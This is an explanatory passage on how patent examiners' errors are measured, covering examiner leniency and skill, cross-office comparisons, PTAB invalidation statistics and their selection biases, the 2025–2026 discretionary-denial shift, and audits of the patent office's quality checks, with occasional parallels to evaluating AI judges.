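Here sᵣ is examiner r's share of the applications in the subclass, and wᵣ is that examiner's share of all the applications. Suppose an art unit has two examiners who each do half the work. If they also split a subclass evenly, D is 0. If one of them gets the entire subclass, D is ln 2, or about 0.69. Multiplying D by twice the number of applications in the subclass gives a standard test statistic. When one examiner gets all 20 applications in a subclass, the statistic is 27.7, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only one time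 in twenty.

Righi and Simcoe found more concentration than chance would produce, especially in biotechnology, chemistry, mechanical engineering and semiconductors. Concentration was weaker in computing, perhaps because examiners there are generalists or because the official categories describe software poorly. The data gave some support to both. Even within one subclass, two applications were more likely to share an examiner if their titles and abstracts used similar words, so the sorting was finer than the official categories. They found no sign that supervisors steered the broadest or most important applications to particular people.

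Researchers who assume that applications are assigned at random can still mistake specialisation for leniency, because an examiner who handles a young subfield with little prior art will grant more patents than one who handles a crowded subfield. The usual remedy is to compare only applications in the same technology and year. That helps, but the technology categories are coarse, and an application's category can change during examination as its claims change. Almost 70 percent of the granted patents in Righi and Simcoe's data ended up in a different main subclass from the one they started in. Researchers who use the final subclass are therefore adjusting partly for what the examiner did.

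Feng and Jaravel (2020), in *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, found two better remedies. They identified a large group of art units where the last digit of the serial number did determine the examiner, so specialisation could not affect the comparison. For art units with a lot of specialisation, they used the fact that an examiner who has just finished some applications is more likely to receive the next one. That timing should have little to do with the next application's merits. Both methods gave results similar to those from a plain comparison within technology and year.

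This is good evidence that the plain comparison was adequate for the outcomes Feng and Jaravel studied. Other studies that assumed random assignment would each need their own check. Non-random assignment is less of a problem for the promotion studies than for most, because an examiner who specialises in a subfield before a promotion probably still works in it afterwards.

### The patents that lenient examiners issue

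Feng and Jaravel studied what happens to patents after the grant. They estimated an effect for each examiner, which is how much the outcomes of that examiner's patents differ from those of other patents in the same technology and year. If an examiner issued only ten patents and one led to a lawsuit, the examiner's lawsuit rate would be 10 percent, but that might just be bad luck. They therefore pulled each estimate toward the average, and pulled harder when an examiner had issued few patents.

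The remaining differences were large. An increase of one standard deviation in the examiner effect, roughly the step from an average examiner to one who ranks above five-sixths of the others, raised later citations by 24 percent, litigation by 64 percent, and purchases by patent assertion entities by 63 percent. These companies, often called patent trolls, buy patents and earn money by licensing them and suing over them.

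Feng and Jaravel call an examiner lenient if the examiner demands few changes to the text of an application before granting it, which is different from having a high grant rate. For example, a claim to "a vehicle with a fabric top" may deserve a patent only after the applicant narrows it, and an examiner who doesn't insist on this issues a patent that covers too much. One of Feng and Jaravel's measures of leniency is the change in words per claim during examination, since extra words usually narrow a claim. One standard deviation more leniency on this measure was associated with 40.5 percent more litigation by patent assertion entities and 13.9 percent more by companies that make products.

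Patents granted by lenient examiners were also more likely to be invalid on three measures: court rulings, trials at the patent office, and owners' own requests to have a defective patent reissued. Feng and Jaravel acknowledge that the link to leniency is a correlation. Near-random assignment shows that the examiner affects validity, but not which of the examiner's habits is responsible. An examiner who demands few changes may also search badly or write unclear opinions.

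Feng and Jaravel argue that the damage comes mainly from how examiners shape patents rather than from which applications they grant. Their evidence is that the differences between examiners stayed as large after adjusting for each examiner's average grant rate and for rough signs of merit, such as the applicant's patenting record. This adjustment removes differences in leniency at the final decision but not differences in skill, because two examiners can grant the same share of applications and still choose very different ones.

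### Two judges with the same pass rate

The pass rate of any judge, human or AI, depends on three quantities:

g = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here g is the pass rate and p is the share of items that are sound, meaning they meet the standard. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound items that the judge passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsound items that the judge passes. A more lenient judge has a higher TPR and FPR. A more skilled judge has a higher TPR for the same FPR, or a lower FPR for the same TPR.

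Suppose 700 of 1,000 items are sound. Judge A passes 90 percent of the sound items and 40 percent of the unsound ones, and judge B passes 96 percent and 26 percent.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items passed, out of 700 | 630 | 672 |
| Unsound items passed, out of 300 | 120 | 78 |
| Total passed | 750 | 750 |
| Share of passed items that are unsound | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Sound items rejected | 70 | 28 |

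Both judges pass 75 percent of the items, but B makes fewer errors of both kinds. A manager who saw only pass rates would think the two were interchangeable.

With a later verdict on each item, random assignment allows a test for differences in skill. Imagine that a judge ranks items by how sound they look and passes everything above a cutoff. If the judge lowers the cutoff, some additional items pass and none of the earlier ones drop out. Each additional item is either sound or unsound, so each additional pass adds between zero and one false pass. The same limits apply when we compare two equally skilled judges who use different cutoffs. In symbols, the slope from one judge to the other is

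change in false passes ÷ change in passes = (1 − p)ΔFPR ÷ [pΔTPR + (1 − p)ΔFPR]

where Δ is the difference between the two judges. If the more lenient judge passes at least as many sound items and at least as many unsound ones, this ratio must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose judge A lowered the cutoff and began to pass 95 percent of the sound items and 55 percent of the unsound ones. That makes 830 passes and 165 false passes, so 80 additional passes have brought 45 additional false ones, a slope of 0.56.

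Judge C passes 80 percent of the sound items and 50 percent of the unsound ones. C passes 710 items in total, 40 fewer than judge A, but makes 150 false passes, 30 more than A. The slope is therefore −0.75. Changing A's cutoff could not produce C's results, so the two judges must differ in skill.

The test can prove that judges differ in skill, but not that they are equally skilled. Judge D passes 90 percent of the sound items, as A does, but 60 percent of the unsound ones. D's 60 additional passes are all false, so the slope is exactly 1. D looks like a worse judge than A, but the test can't rule out equal skill, because A would have the same record if A lowered the cutoff and the next 60 items all happened to be unsound.

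The test also gives false alarms if the judges receive different mixes of items. Suppose judge A receives another 1,000 items, of which only 600 are sound, and A's skill and cutoff stay the same. A now passes 700 items, 160 of them unsound. That is 50 fewer passes and 40 more false passes than before, a slope of −0.8, so the two sets of results appear to come from judges of different skill. Righi and Simcoe's finding is therefore very important for any attempt to rank examiners.

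Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) developed this approach in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of radiologists who read chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system. Within a hospital, chance largely determined which radiologist read an X-ray. Declaring a patient free of pneumonia corresponds to a pass, and missing a case of pneumonia to a false pass. Radiologists who declared fewer patients free of pneumonia tended to miss more cases, as judge C did compared with judge A. If all the radiologists had been equally skilled, these radiologists should have missed fewer cases than the others, or the same number.

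In their statistical model, differences in skill could explain 39 percent of the variation in radiologists' decisions. The model also suggests why the less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia so often. Radiologists considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, so those who had trouble telling whether a patient had pneumonia leaned toward diagnosing it, which made them look strict.

In patent examination, by contrast, low skill probably looks like leniency, because a poor search usually ends in a grant. Consistent with this, specialised examiners in Righi and Simcoe's data granted fewer patents and narrowed the claims more, perhaps because they know where to look for prior art. A weak AI judge could look lenient or strict, depending on which default its developer chose.

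### In search of a later verdict

The radiologist study was possible because patients with undiagnosed pneumonia tend to stay ill, and another doctor soon records the disease. Patent decisions have no such follow-up. Few patents reach a court, and refused applications get even less attention. Researchers have tried using court rulings and the decisions of foreign patent offices as substitutes.

Cockburn and colleagues studied 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit decided between 1997 and 2000. The court upheld 48 percent of them. Neither the examiner's experience nor the examiner's workload, measured as patents issued in the previous three months, was clearly related to whether the court upheld a patent. This seems to contradict Shu and colleagues, who found that PTAB judges invalidated busy examiners' patents more often.

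However, 182 patents are too few to tell whether workload has no effect or quite a large one. In the simpler version of the analysis, patents were about 7 percentage points less likely to survive when workload was one standard deviation higher, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Adjusting for technology and year changed the sign of the estimate. Cockburn and colleagues declined to draw policy conclusions from the result without a larger sample.

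The one clear relationship was that the court was more likely to strike down patents from examiners whose patents attract many citations from later patents. One standard deviation more citations per patent for an examiner went with a drop of about 14 percentage points in the chance that a patent survived. The number of citations to the litigated patent made no difference by itself. Examiners who allow broad claims would produce this pattern, since a broad patent overlaps with more later inventions and is easier to attack. But examiners in fast-moving fields might produce it too, and adjusting for 35 technology groups may not have ruled that out.

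Counting lawsuits instead of rulings gives a much larger sample but a more ambiguous measure of patent quality. Patently-O's *Patent Examiners and Litigation Study* (2014) looked at about 12,000 patents that were in litigation in 2010 and 2011. Examiners with three to five years of experience who granted 45 to 60 patents a year accounted for a larger share of these than of all patents. The most productive veterans, with over eight years of experience and more than 80 grants a year, accounted for a smaller share. This is weak evidence against the idea that high output leads to bad patents.

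Foreign decisions are useful because they also cover refused applications. Lemley and Sampat could match 2,140 of their applications to a final decision at the European Patent Office. The US office granted 1,143 of the 1,271 applications that the European office granted, or 90 percent, and 525 of the 869 that it rejected, or 60 percent. If the European decisions were all correct, these percentages are the US office's TPR and FPR, and 31 percent of the US grants in this group were false passes.

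Veterans and newcomers were about equally likely to grant the applications that Europe granted, but veterans granted more of those that Europe rejected. If Europe's decisions are taken as correct, veterans resemble judge D, whose additional passes were all false. This suggests that veterans examine less well and don't just set a lower bar, but a slope near 1 can't prove it. Lemley and Sampat are also reluctant to treat Europe's decisions as a gold standard, because critics accuse the European office of laxity too.

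*The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* (Schuster, 2023) assumes that the European decision is correct. By that measure, American examiners who reject unusually often for lack of novelty or for obviousness are more likely to decide correctly. The European office is stricter than the American one, so a strict American examiner would agree with it more often overall just by applying a similar standard. But Schuster reports that strict examiners did better on both grants and rejections. An examiner who was only stricter would reject more good applications along with the bad ones, so this result points to a difference in skill, provided the European decisions are sound.

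Schuster also measured noise, meaning random variation between examiners' decisions, and found some evidence that experienced examiners vary less than new ones about novelty but more about obviousness. The data do not show why. One reason may be that examiners can learn to check a claim against a single document for novelty, while obviousness takes more personal judgment. Examiners may settle into their own habits of judgment as they gain authority and are supervised less.

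### One invention, several patent offices

Patent examination comes closest to repeating a judgment when several national offices examine the same invention. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) covers 408,133 inventions whose owners applied for patents in at least two of the five largest offices between 2000 and 2006. The offices reached conflicting decisions on 31.3 percent of them.

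A conflict can arise because one office has a lower standard or because an examiner made a mistake. To separate these, the team assumed that office j grants a patent on invention i when

cᵢ > τⱼ + xᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here cᵢ is the merit of the invention, which is the same everywhere, and τⱼ is the office's standard. The term xᵢⱼ adjusts for features of the application, such as whether the applicant is local, and εᵢⱼ is random error by the examiner. Nobody can observe merit directly, so the model estimates it from the pattern of grants and refusals. The standards are on a scale where China's is 0 and the typical size of the random error is 1. Japan had the highest standard at 2.40, followed by Europe at 1.84, Korea at 1.21 and the United States at 0.90.

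By this estimate, different standards caused the conflicts over 20.8 percent of the inventions, and conflicts over 10.5 percent involved a mistake. For 25.2 percent of the patents that the US office granted, at least one other office refused the application. That 25.2 percent consists of 19.2 percent where the US standard was lower, 4.8 percent where another office made a mistake, and only 1.2 percent where the US office broke its own standard. A European refusal is therefore weak evidence that a US examiner made a mistake by US standards, which weakens Schuster's assumption in particular.

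Japan, the strictest office, had the highest share of mistaken grants. Each office's TPR and FPR by its own standard, which can be calculated from the team's counts, show why.

| Office | Applications that met the office's own standard | Of those, share granted (TPR) | Of the rest, share granted (FPR) | Share of grants that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 98.8% | 97.3% | 17.0% | 0.2% |
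| United States | 95.4% | 94.6% | 24.4% | 1.2% |
| Korea | 88.5% | 92.9% | 18.8% | 2.5% |
| Europe | 75.5% | 95.4% | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Japan | 67.6% | 96.7% | 21.2% | 9.5% |

Japanese examiners did slightly better than American ones on both sound and unsound applications, yet the share of their grants that were mistakes was about eight times as large. The whole difference comes from p, because almost a third of applications were unsound by Japan's high standard, so its examiners had many more chances to grant one by mistake.

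The similar error rates across offices partly result from the model's assumptions. The model gives examiners in every office the same typical amount of random error, so it can't detect differences in skill between offices. It also treats errors in different offices as independent, and it counts every decision about an invention as correct if all the offices agreed. If Japan, Europe and the United States all overlooked the same obscure thesis, the resulting patents would count as sound. Because of such shared blind spots, or errors that several judges make together, the true share of mistaken grants could be well above 1.2 percent.

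The sample also makes the US office look better than it is. The office's grant rate was 91 percent in this sample, compared with 72 percent in Lemley and Sampat's. Companies tend to file their more valuable inventions abroad, and the two studies may also count abandoned applications differently. An earlier version of the paper, by de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster, found that grants that broke an office's own standard were generally more common in newer fields, such as software and biotechnology, than in mechanical engineering. An average over all fields therefore probably understates the errors in the least familiar technologies.

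AI judges avoid the assignment problem if they all evaluate the same outputs, but the lack of a later verdict is harder to overcome. If two AI judges apply the same standard and disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. To estimate a judge's TPR and FPR, the developer needs some outputs whose quality is already known. The developer could also use the two rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate for its errors.

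The share of passed outputs that are bad depends on the system under review as well as on the judge, so even a developer who has measured both rates should interpret it with care. When 700 of the 1,000 items were sound, 16.0 percent of judge A's passes were unsound. If the system improves until 900 are sound, that share falls to 4.7 percent, even though A still passes 40 percent of the unsound items.

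## What the later invalidation of patents can and cannot show

Most patents are never challenged after they are granted, but more than a thousand are each year. If a court or the patent office finds that an invention never met the legal tests, the patent is invalid and the examiner's grant appears to have been a false pass. *Patent Invalidation Costs* (2024) traces this second check to the start of the US patent system in 1790. Invalidations are the most direct record of examiners' errors and help explain how those errors happen. They are a poor measure of how common the errors are, because challengers choose which patents to attack and the patent office decides which challenges to hear.

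### Four ways to attack a patent

In an American court, a company accused of infringing a patent can argue that the patent is invalid. The court presumes the patent is valid, so the company needs clear and convincing evidence.

A challenger can instead petition the PTAB for an inter partes review, arguing that earlier patents or publications make the invention old or obvious. The office first decides whether to admit the petition, a step called institution. It can admit the petition only if it shows a reasonable likelihood that the challenger will win on at least one claim. Both sides then submit evidence, often including expert testimony, and a panel of judges issues a final decision. To win, the challenger has to show only that invalidity is more likely than not (Banner Witcoff, 2025). A related procedure, post-grant review, allows more kinds of argument but is open only for the first nine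 months after the grant.

The third route is reexamination. Anyone can ask the office to examine a patent again because of a "substantial new question of patentability." Examiners in a specialist unit do this, and the challenger has little part in it after the request.

At the European Patent Office, anyone can oppose a patent within nine months of its grant. A panel of three hears the case, and the examiner who handled the application may be one of them.

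### One year of petitions, seven rates

USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025) shows how much an invalidation rate depends on its denominator. In fiscal 2025, 1,470 petitions reached an outcome. The office refused to admit 644 of them, the parties settled 368, and 71 ended in other ways, such as the owner conceding. The remaining 387 reached a final decision. Judges struck down every claim at issue in 250 of those decisions, some claims in 75, and none in 62. The rate at which patents lost every claim at issue was therefore about 65% of final decisions, but 17% of all petitions that reached an outcome.

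| Denominator | What counts as a loss for the owner | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 387 final decisions | At least one claim struck down (325) | 84% |
| 6,471 claims in final decisions | Claim struck down (5,051) | 78% |
| 387 final decisions | Every claim at issue struck down (250) | 65% |
| 10,767 claims admitted for review | Claim struck down (5,051) | 47% |
| 22,524 claims challenged | Claim struck down (5,051) | 22% |
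| 1,234 patents challenged | Every claim at issue struck down (230) | 19% |
| 1,470 petitions | Every claim at issue struck down (250) | 17% |

All seven rates are correct. A patent owner deciding whether to fight to the end would use the 65 percent figure, while a company deciding whether to file a petition would use a figure closer to 17 percent, although many settlements also give the challenger some of what it wants.

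None of these seven figures measures the share of all granted patents that are invalid. The office grants about 365,000 patents a year. The 1,234 challenged patents equal about 0.3 percent of that number, and the 230 that lost every claim at issue equal about one in 1,600.

Suppose challengers test a share t of all patents, and a share q of those prove invalid. The invalid share of all patents, r, is

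r = t × q + (1 − t) × u

where u is the invalid share of the patents that nobody tested. Even if t were 1 percent and q were 65 percent, r could be anything from 0.65 percent, if every untested patent were valid, to 99.65 percent, if none were. Any estimate of r is almost entirely an estimate of u, which the PTAB's figures do not contain.

### How a patent gets as far as a decision

The tested patents are not a fair sample of the rest, because a patent goes through three filters before it reaches a final decision. If they were a fair sample, u would equal q.

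The first filter is the challenger's choice of which patents to attack. A challenge is expensive, so companies attack patents that stand in their way and that they think they can beat. More than 80 percent of inter partes reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the challenger also disputes the patent's validity, according to office figures in C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026). These patents are also unusual. USPTO's *A study of unpatentability findings in inter partes review* (2024) looked at 166 patents that had lost at least one main claim in 2021. On average, 218 earlier documents had come up during their examination, compared with 55.7 for all patents issued that year. About a third of them descended from three or more earlier applications, compared with 6 percent of all patents.

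Such patents are probably harder to examine, which would make them invalid more often than most. But they are also more valuable, so challengers will attack even fairly strong ones. No one challenges a weak patent that its owner never enforces.

The second filter is the judges' decision about which petitions to admit. When they turn away petitions that look unlikely to succeed, strong challenges make up a larger share of the cases that reach a final decision, which raises the invalidation rate among those cases.

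Settlement removes many of the remaining disputes. IPWatchdog's *Fallacy Dispelled* (2025) applies a theory by Priest and Klein, which predicts that two sides who agree about the likely result will settle to save the cost of a trial. Imagine 100 disputed patents. Both sides can see that 40 are invalid and 40 are valid, and the other 20 could go either way. The parties settle the first 80 disputes and take the other 20 to trial, where courts invalidate about half of the patents. Now imagine that 70 are clearly invalid and 10 clearly valid. The true share of invalid patents has risen from 50 to 80 percent, but only the 20 close cases go to trial, so the invalidation rate at trial is still about 50 percent.

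Court figures are close to the 50 percent that the theory predicts. *Where's the Innovation* (Miller 2013) cites a count by Allison and Lemley of 299 patents whose validity American courts decided between 1989 and 1996. The courts found 138 of them, or 46 percent, invalid. The PTAB's 65 percent is further from the prediction. Admission may explain some of the difference, and so may unequal stakes, since the theory assumes that both sides have about as much to gain or lose. The theory is a good reason not to treat an invalidation rate as a measure of patent quality, but it cannot be used to work out whether the true share of invalid patents is higher or lower than that rate.

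### Estimates for the patents that nobody attacked

Miller tried to correct for selection statistically. He studied 980 patents that courts had tested for novelty or obviousness in cases filed between 2000 and 2010, and used a probit model with a selection correction. In its standard form, such a model has two parts:

patent i reaches a decision if zᵢγ + uᵢ > 0

the court finds it invalid if xᵢβ + eᵢ > 0

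Here zᵢ and xᵢ are recorded features of the patent and the parties, γ and β are the weights the model estimates for them, and uᵢ and eᵢ stand for everything unrecorded. If uᵢ and eᵢ are positively correlated, the unrecorded features that bring a patent to a decision also make it more likely to be invalidated, so the decided patents are worse than the rest. The model estimates this correlation, then uses the second part alone to predict how a decision would turn out for any patent, litigated or not.

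Miller estimated that courts would find 28 percent of all patents at least partly invalid. The figure was 39 percent for software patents, 56 percent for business method patents and 61 percent for patents owned by licensing firms. These estimates assume that uᵢ and eᵢ follow a joint normal distribution. They are also much more trustworthy if some recorded feature affects whether a case reaches a decision but not whether the patent is valid, and such features are hard to find.

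*Why most patents are invalid* (Henkel and Zischka, 2015) reports a far higher figure for Germany, where a separate Federal Patent Court hears challenges to validity. From 2010 to 2012, that court found 45 percent of the patents it decided on fully invalid and another 33 percent partly invalid. Henkel and Zischka interviewed 15 patent attorneys, lawyers and judges, surveyed 320 attorneys and lawyers, and analysed the court's decisions statistically. All three methods suggested that randomly chosen patents would do about as badly or slightly worse, with about 47 percent fully invalid and 82 percent at least partly invalid.

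Henkel, in a talk also titled *Why most patents are invalid*, argues that fewer than half of German patent challenges end in a decision and that those that do involve stronger patents, contrary to the usual suspicion that courts see the worst ones. That would follow if owners of very weak patents usually settle. But challengers with very weak cases also have reason to settle, so the direction of the bias depends on which side does so more often.

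Critics dispute how the patents were sampled and counted. IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016) reports Aloys Hüttermann's objection that only about half of the companies sued for infringement in Germany challenge the patent. He infers that the other half think the patent is probably valid. If they are right, and 22 percent of the challenged patents survive, then about 61 percent of litigated patents are valid. However, a company might also not challenge a weak patent because it has a cheaper defence, for example that its product doesn't infringe.

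IPKat also objects to treating every partial invalidation as a loss, since owners often give up only a minor part of what the patent covers. Henkel and Zischka partly allow for this with a calculation that counts half of the partial invalidations as losses, which lowers the share of decisions that owners lose from 78 percent to 62 percent. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition believe a model of how disputes come to court would give a more accurate estimate than these earlier attempts.

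Among the lower estimates, the Sunwater Institute (2024) puts the US office's wrongful grants below 9 percent and concludes that the office rejects valid claims more often than it grants invalid ones. De Rassenfosse and colleagues' comparison of national offices put wrongful grants at only 1.2 percent, but their method missed any error that all the offices shared.

The estimates therefore range from about 1 to 82 percent, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Miller considered only novelty and obviousness under the demanding standard of American courts, whereas the German figures cover every ground for invalidity, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues measured each office against its own past practice. The rest of the spread comes from assumptions about patents that no one has tested. It would be a mistake to quote any of these figures as the error rate of patent examiners.

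### What the examiners had not seen

Invalidated patents are more useful as evidence of how examiners make mistakes. The office's study of 2021 decisions covered 304 successful arguments against the 166 patents. In 93 percent of them, the challenger relied on at least one document that had not come up during the original examination. The other 22 arguments relied only on documents from the examination, and in half of those the judges credited expert testimony that the examiner never had.

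On this evidence, most known false passes come from incomplete searches, and few from misjudging a document the examiner already had. The 93 percent figure probably overstates this, because the law lets the office refuse a petition that repeats prior art it has already considered. Challengers therefore have good reason to look for new prior art even when the old documents would have been enough.

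The office then tested whether examiners could have found the missing documents. For 133 of the arguments, the main new document was an American patent or application. Reviewers searched for each one without reading the judges' decision, and counted a search as successful if the document appeared in a set of fewer than 500 results. They found 71 of the 133. The office concluded that a reasonable search would not have found the other 62, or 47 percent.

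In a further test in the same study, USPTO reviewers repeated the original examiners' searches with today's tools and found only 18 of the 133 documents. Fresh searches, also with today's tools, found 57 that the repeated searches had missed, so the difference must come largely from where and how the original examiners chose to look.

Time was probably part of the reason. According to the study, a challenger may spend eight to ten days on the search alone, while an examiner has about eight to ten hours. A search that returns the right document among 499 others does not help an examiner who has no time to read them. Henkel and Zischka also found that new prior art was the main reason German courts disagreed with the patent office, and that large companies were more likely to get a patent fully invalidated.

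So challenges expose errors largely because the challenger brings evidence that the examiner lacked. An AI judge that re-reviews an output with the same budget and search method may therefore miss much of what the first judge missed. It should find more if it searches differently or for longer.

### When the second verdict is wrong

Courts and boards make mistakes too, and they don't all apply the same test. The PTAB can invalidate a patent on evidence that would not be enough in court, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. Examiners also read claims more broadly than PTAB judges now do. The judges in the 2021 cases were looking back about 12 years and had expert advice on what had been obvious at the time. Miller found that invalidity rates differed significantly between trial courts, and that the appeals court was more likely than they were to find a patent invalid.

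Who sits on the panel can also affect the outcome. In a study of European oppositions, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition treat the original examiner's participation as a factor that shifts the outcome for reasons unrelated to the patent. Their method works only if the examiner's presence changes the result.

How much such mistakes matter depends on which patents the board reviews. Suppose it strikes down 90 percent of invalid patents and 15 percent of valid ones. If challengers bring it 1,000 patents, two-thirds of them invalid, it strikes down about 650, of which 50 are valid, so 92 percent of its invalidations are correct. If it instead reviews 1,000 randomly chosen patents, 10 percent of them invalid, it strikes down 225, of which 135 are valid, so only 40 percent of its invalidations are correct. A developer who moves from investigating complaints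 to re-reviewing random outputs will have the same problem unless the re-reviewer becomes more accurate.

### What happened when the office admitted fewer challenges

In 2025 the patent office began to refuse many more petitions for reasons unrelated to the patent's validity. Until then, panels of PTAB judges had decided which petitions to admit. In March 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, split the decision in two, as Morrison Foerster's *The Director Decides* describes. The director would first decide whether to refuse a petition on discretionary grounds, and judges would consider the merits of the rest. In October the new director, John Squires, began making both decisions himself.

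The discretionary grounds had little to do with whether the examiner had made a mistake. IPWatchdog's *A Seismic Shift at the USPTO* (2025) reports that the office presumed owners of patents at least six years old had "settled expectations" that nobody could challenge them. The office also often refused a petition when a court was due to try the same dispute before the PTAB could finish. Johnson's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026* reports that the share of petitions admitted fell to 20 percent in August 2025.

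| Fiscal year (from October) | Petitions admitted | Petitions refused | Share of petitions admitted | Share of challenged patents admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% | 74% |
| 2025 | 616 | 619 | 50% | 53% |
| 2026, to the end of June | 314 | 509 | 38% | 42% |

These figures come from the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). An admitted petition could still be rejected later. *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB* (Kass, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Squires had let 24 petitions past the discretionary stage and later decided that he should have refused them.

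USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026) reports that in the first half of fiscal 2026 judges struck down every claim at issue in 149 of 244 final decisions, or 61 percent, compared with 65 percent the year before. The PTAB normally has a year to decide a case after admitting it, so it admitted most of these petitions before refusals became common. The small change in the rate therefore doesn't show that the refusals had no effect on the results of final decisions.

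The larger effect will be on the number of decisions. The office admitted 740 petitions in fiscal 2024, and a year later 250 final decisions struck down every claim at issue, or about 34 for every 100 petitions admitted. At the pace of the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the office would admit about 420 petitions a year. The same ratio would then give about 140 such decisions. Known errors of this kind would fall by more than 40 percent without any change in the quality of the patents.

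The invalidation rate could stay near 65 percent throughout, because a patent's age and a court's schedule are weak indicators of how strong the challenge is. It could even rise. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating IPR Discretionary Denial White Waters with Examiner Error* notes that strong evidence of a material error by the patent office can now outweigh the grounds for refusing to hear a challenge. If that favours the strongest challenges, judges will invalidate a larger share of a smaller number of patents.

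The office has given several reasons for the change. Morgan Lewis' *From Stewart to Squires* (2026) reports that Stewart linked the new procedure to the PTAB's workload. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) argues that Congress gave the decision to the director, who is publicly accountable for it, and meant these reviews to replace litigation and correct examiners' material errors. Squires and Duffy also wanted to end the perception, which they call unfounded, that judges had an interest in admitting cases they would later try.

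Supporters add that repeated challenges wear down small companies. A patent owner who defeats one challenger can still face another. C4IP, an advocacy group, cites a patent office study in which 54 percent of petitions for inter partes review challenged a patent that faced several petitions.

These are reasonable grounds for limiting challenges, but the limits also make it harder to learn about examiners' errors. Patently-O's *An Era of No* (2025) objected that Squires was issuing refusals without written reasons, so readers could not tell whether he had considered the merits. Squires and Duffy reply that PTAB judges studied each case and advised the director. That may be true, but outsiders still cannot tell whether an unexplained refusal turned away a weak challenge or a strong one that came too late.

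The office has since relaxed its approach. Squires refused 15 percent of petitions on discretionary grounds in September 2026, down from about 60 percent in June 2025, and on November 16 the office returned decisions on the merits to the judges. Between July and September it admitted 55 of 96 petitions for inter partes review, or 57 percent, according to Unified Patents, a company that files challenges. But 96 was the fewest decisions in any quarter since 2013. Squires and Duffy say challengers have adapted to the new rules, which probably means many no longer file petitions they expect the office to refuse. So the higher admission rate doesn't mean the office is testing as many patents as it used to.

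Some challengers have turned to reexamination instead. It accounted for 72 percent of challenges at the office in the first nine months of 2026, up from 28 percent a year earlier, though total challenges fell by 27 percent. The change also moved much of the work from judges to examiners. In the third quarter, 52 examiners worked on reexaminations, and 1,354 cases were open when the quarter ended.

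A rule the office proposed in October 2025 would further limit challenges by barring some outright, including reviews of patents whose validity another tribunal has already upheld. The rule was still not final a year later, when *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) reported on a campaign to complete it.

Fewer challenges also leave the USPTO with less to learn from. Since February 2026, it has run monthly training that uses errors found in PTAB proceedings to improve examination. It also conducts internal quality reviews, but GAO found that they probably overstate how well examiners follow the standards.

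The developer of an AI judge could easily have the same control over its error count. If the developer stopped investigating complaints about outputs more than six months old, or about outputs a customer was already disputing elsewhere, confirmed errors would fall even though the judge performed exactly as before. The share of investigated complaints that proved justified might not change. Outsiders could detect this only if the developer also published how many outputs the judge had passed, how many complaints came in, and how many the developer refused to investigate and why. Rewarding people who find faults would bring in more complaints, but it would not help if the developer refused to investigate them.

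## What government audits found in the patent office's quality checks

Outsiders challenge few patents, so the patent office relies mostly on its own checks to learn how often examiners make mistakes. Government auditors have inspected those checks several times since 2015. Their reports show how the checks miss or hide errors, and nearly every flaw in the checks makes examiners' work look better than it is. The auditors did not re-examine the applications, so their reports can't give the true error rate.

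### Three layers of review

In the first layer of quality checks, supervisors must review at least two of each examiner's decisions every quarter, and the results count toward the examiner's annual rating. According to GAO, a supervisor can charge an examiner with an error only if it is a "clear error," meaning one that the office could not have permitted in the circumstances at the time.

The second layer is the Office of Patent Quality Assurance, whose reviewers work outside the examiners' chain of command. Each year they review about 12,000 randomly chosen decisions, or 1 percent of the total, including both rejections and allowances. According to USPTO's *Quality metrics*, one improper or missing rejection of a single claim makes the whole decision "noncompliant." The office reports the results to Congress and uses them in setting managers' bonuses.

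In the third layer, managers in the quality office recheck some of the reviewers' findings. One official called this "checking the checkers."

### What examiners say about output

GAO held six focus groups in 2024 with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. In most groups, examiners said they often don't complete a thorough search because they run out of time. In all six, examiners described working unpaid hours or during paid leave to meet their output goals. Taking leave lowers an examiner's goal for the period, so working during that leave lets the examiner catch up. The patent office pays bonuses for output and speed but not for quality. One examiner said that quality "should be good enough" and output "as high as possible."

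Participation was voluntary, and GAO did not measure how common these practices are. But the office's own surveys of examiners contain similar complaints.

The office replies that it has already given examiners more time. It raised the average allotment by about 9 percent after a review in 2019, and counted 27 percent fewer noncompliant decisions in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2020. That drop fits the earlier evidence that examiners do better work with more time. However, the office also changed its performance ratings and search tools in those years, and GAO found that it had not rigorously tested the effect of the extra time.

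### How to fail every review and still pass

For examiners at grade GS-12 and above, the quality rating depends mainly on an error rate:

error rate = reviewed decisions with a charged error ÷ all decisions the examiner issued that year

The average examiner issues about 140 decisions a year, and a supervisor has to review only eight. The error rate is the number of decisions found to have a clear error divided by all the decisions the examiner issued, including those nobody reviewed. If all eight reviewed decisions contain a clear error, the rate is 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7 percent, and the examiner still passes because the limit is 6.49 percent. The average examiner would need errors in at least ten reviewed decisions to fail, and fewer than 20 percent of examiners had that many reviews in any year from 2021 to 2023.

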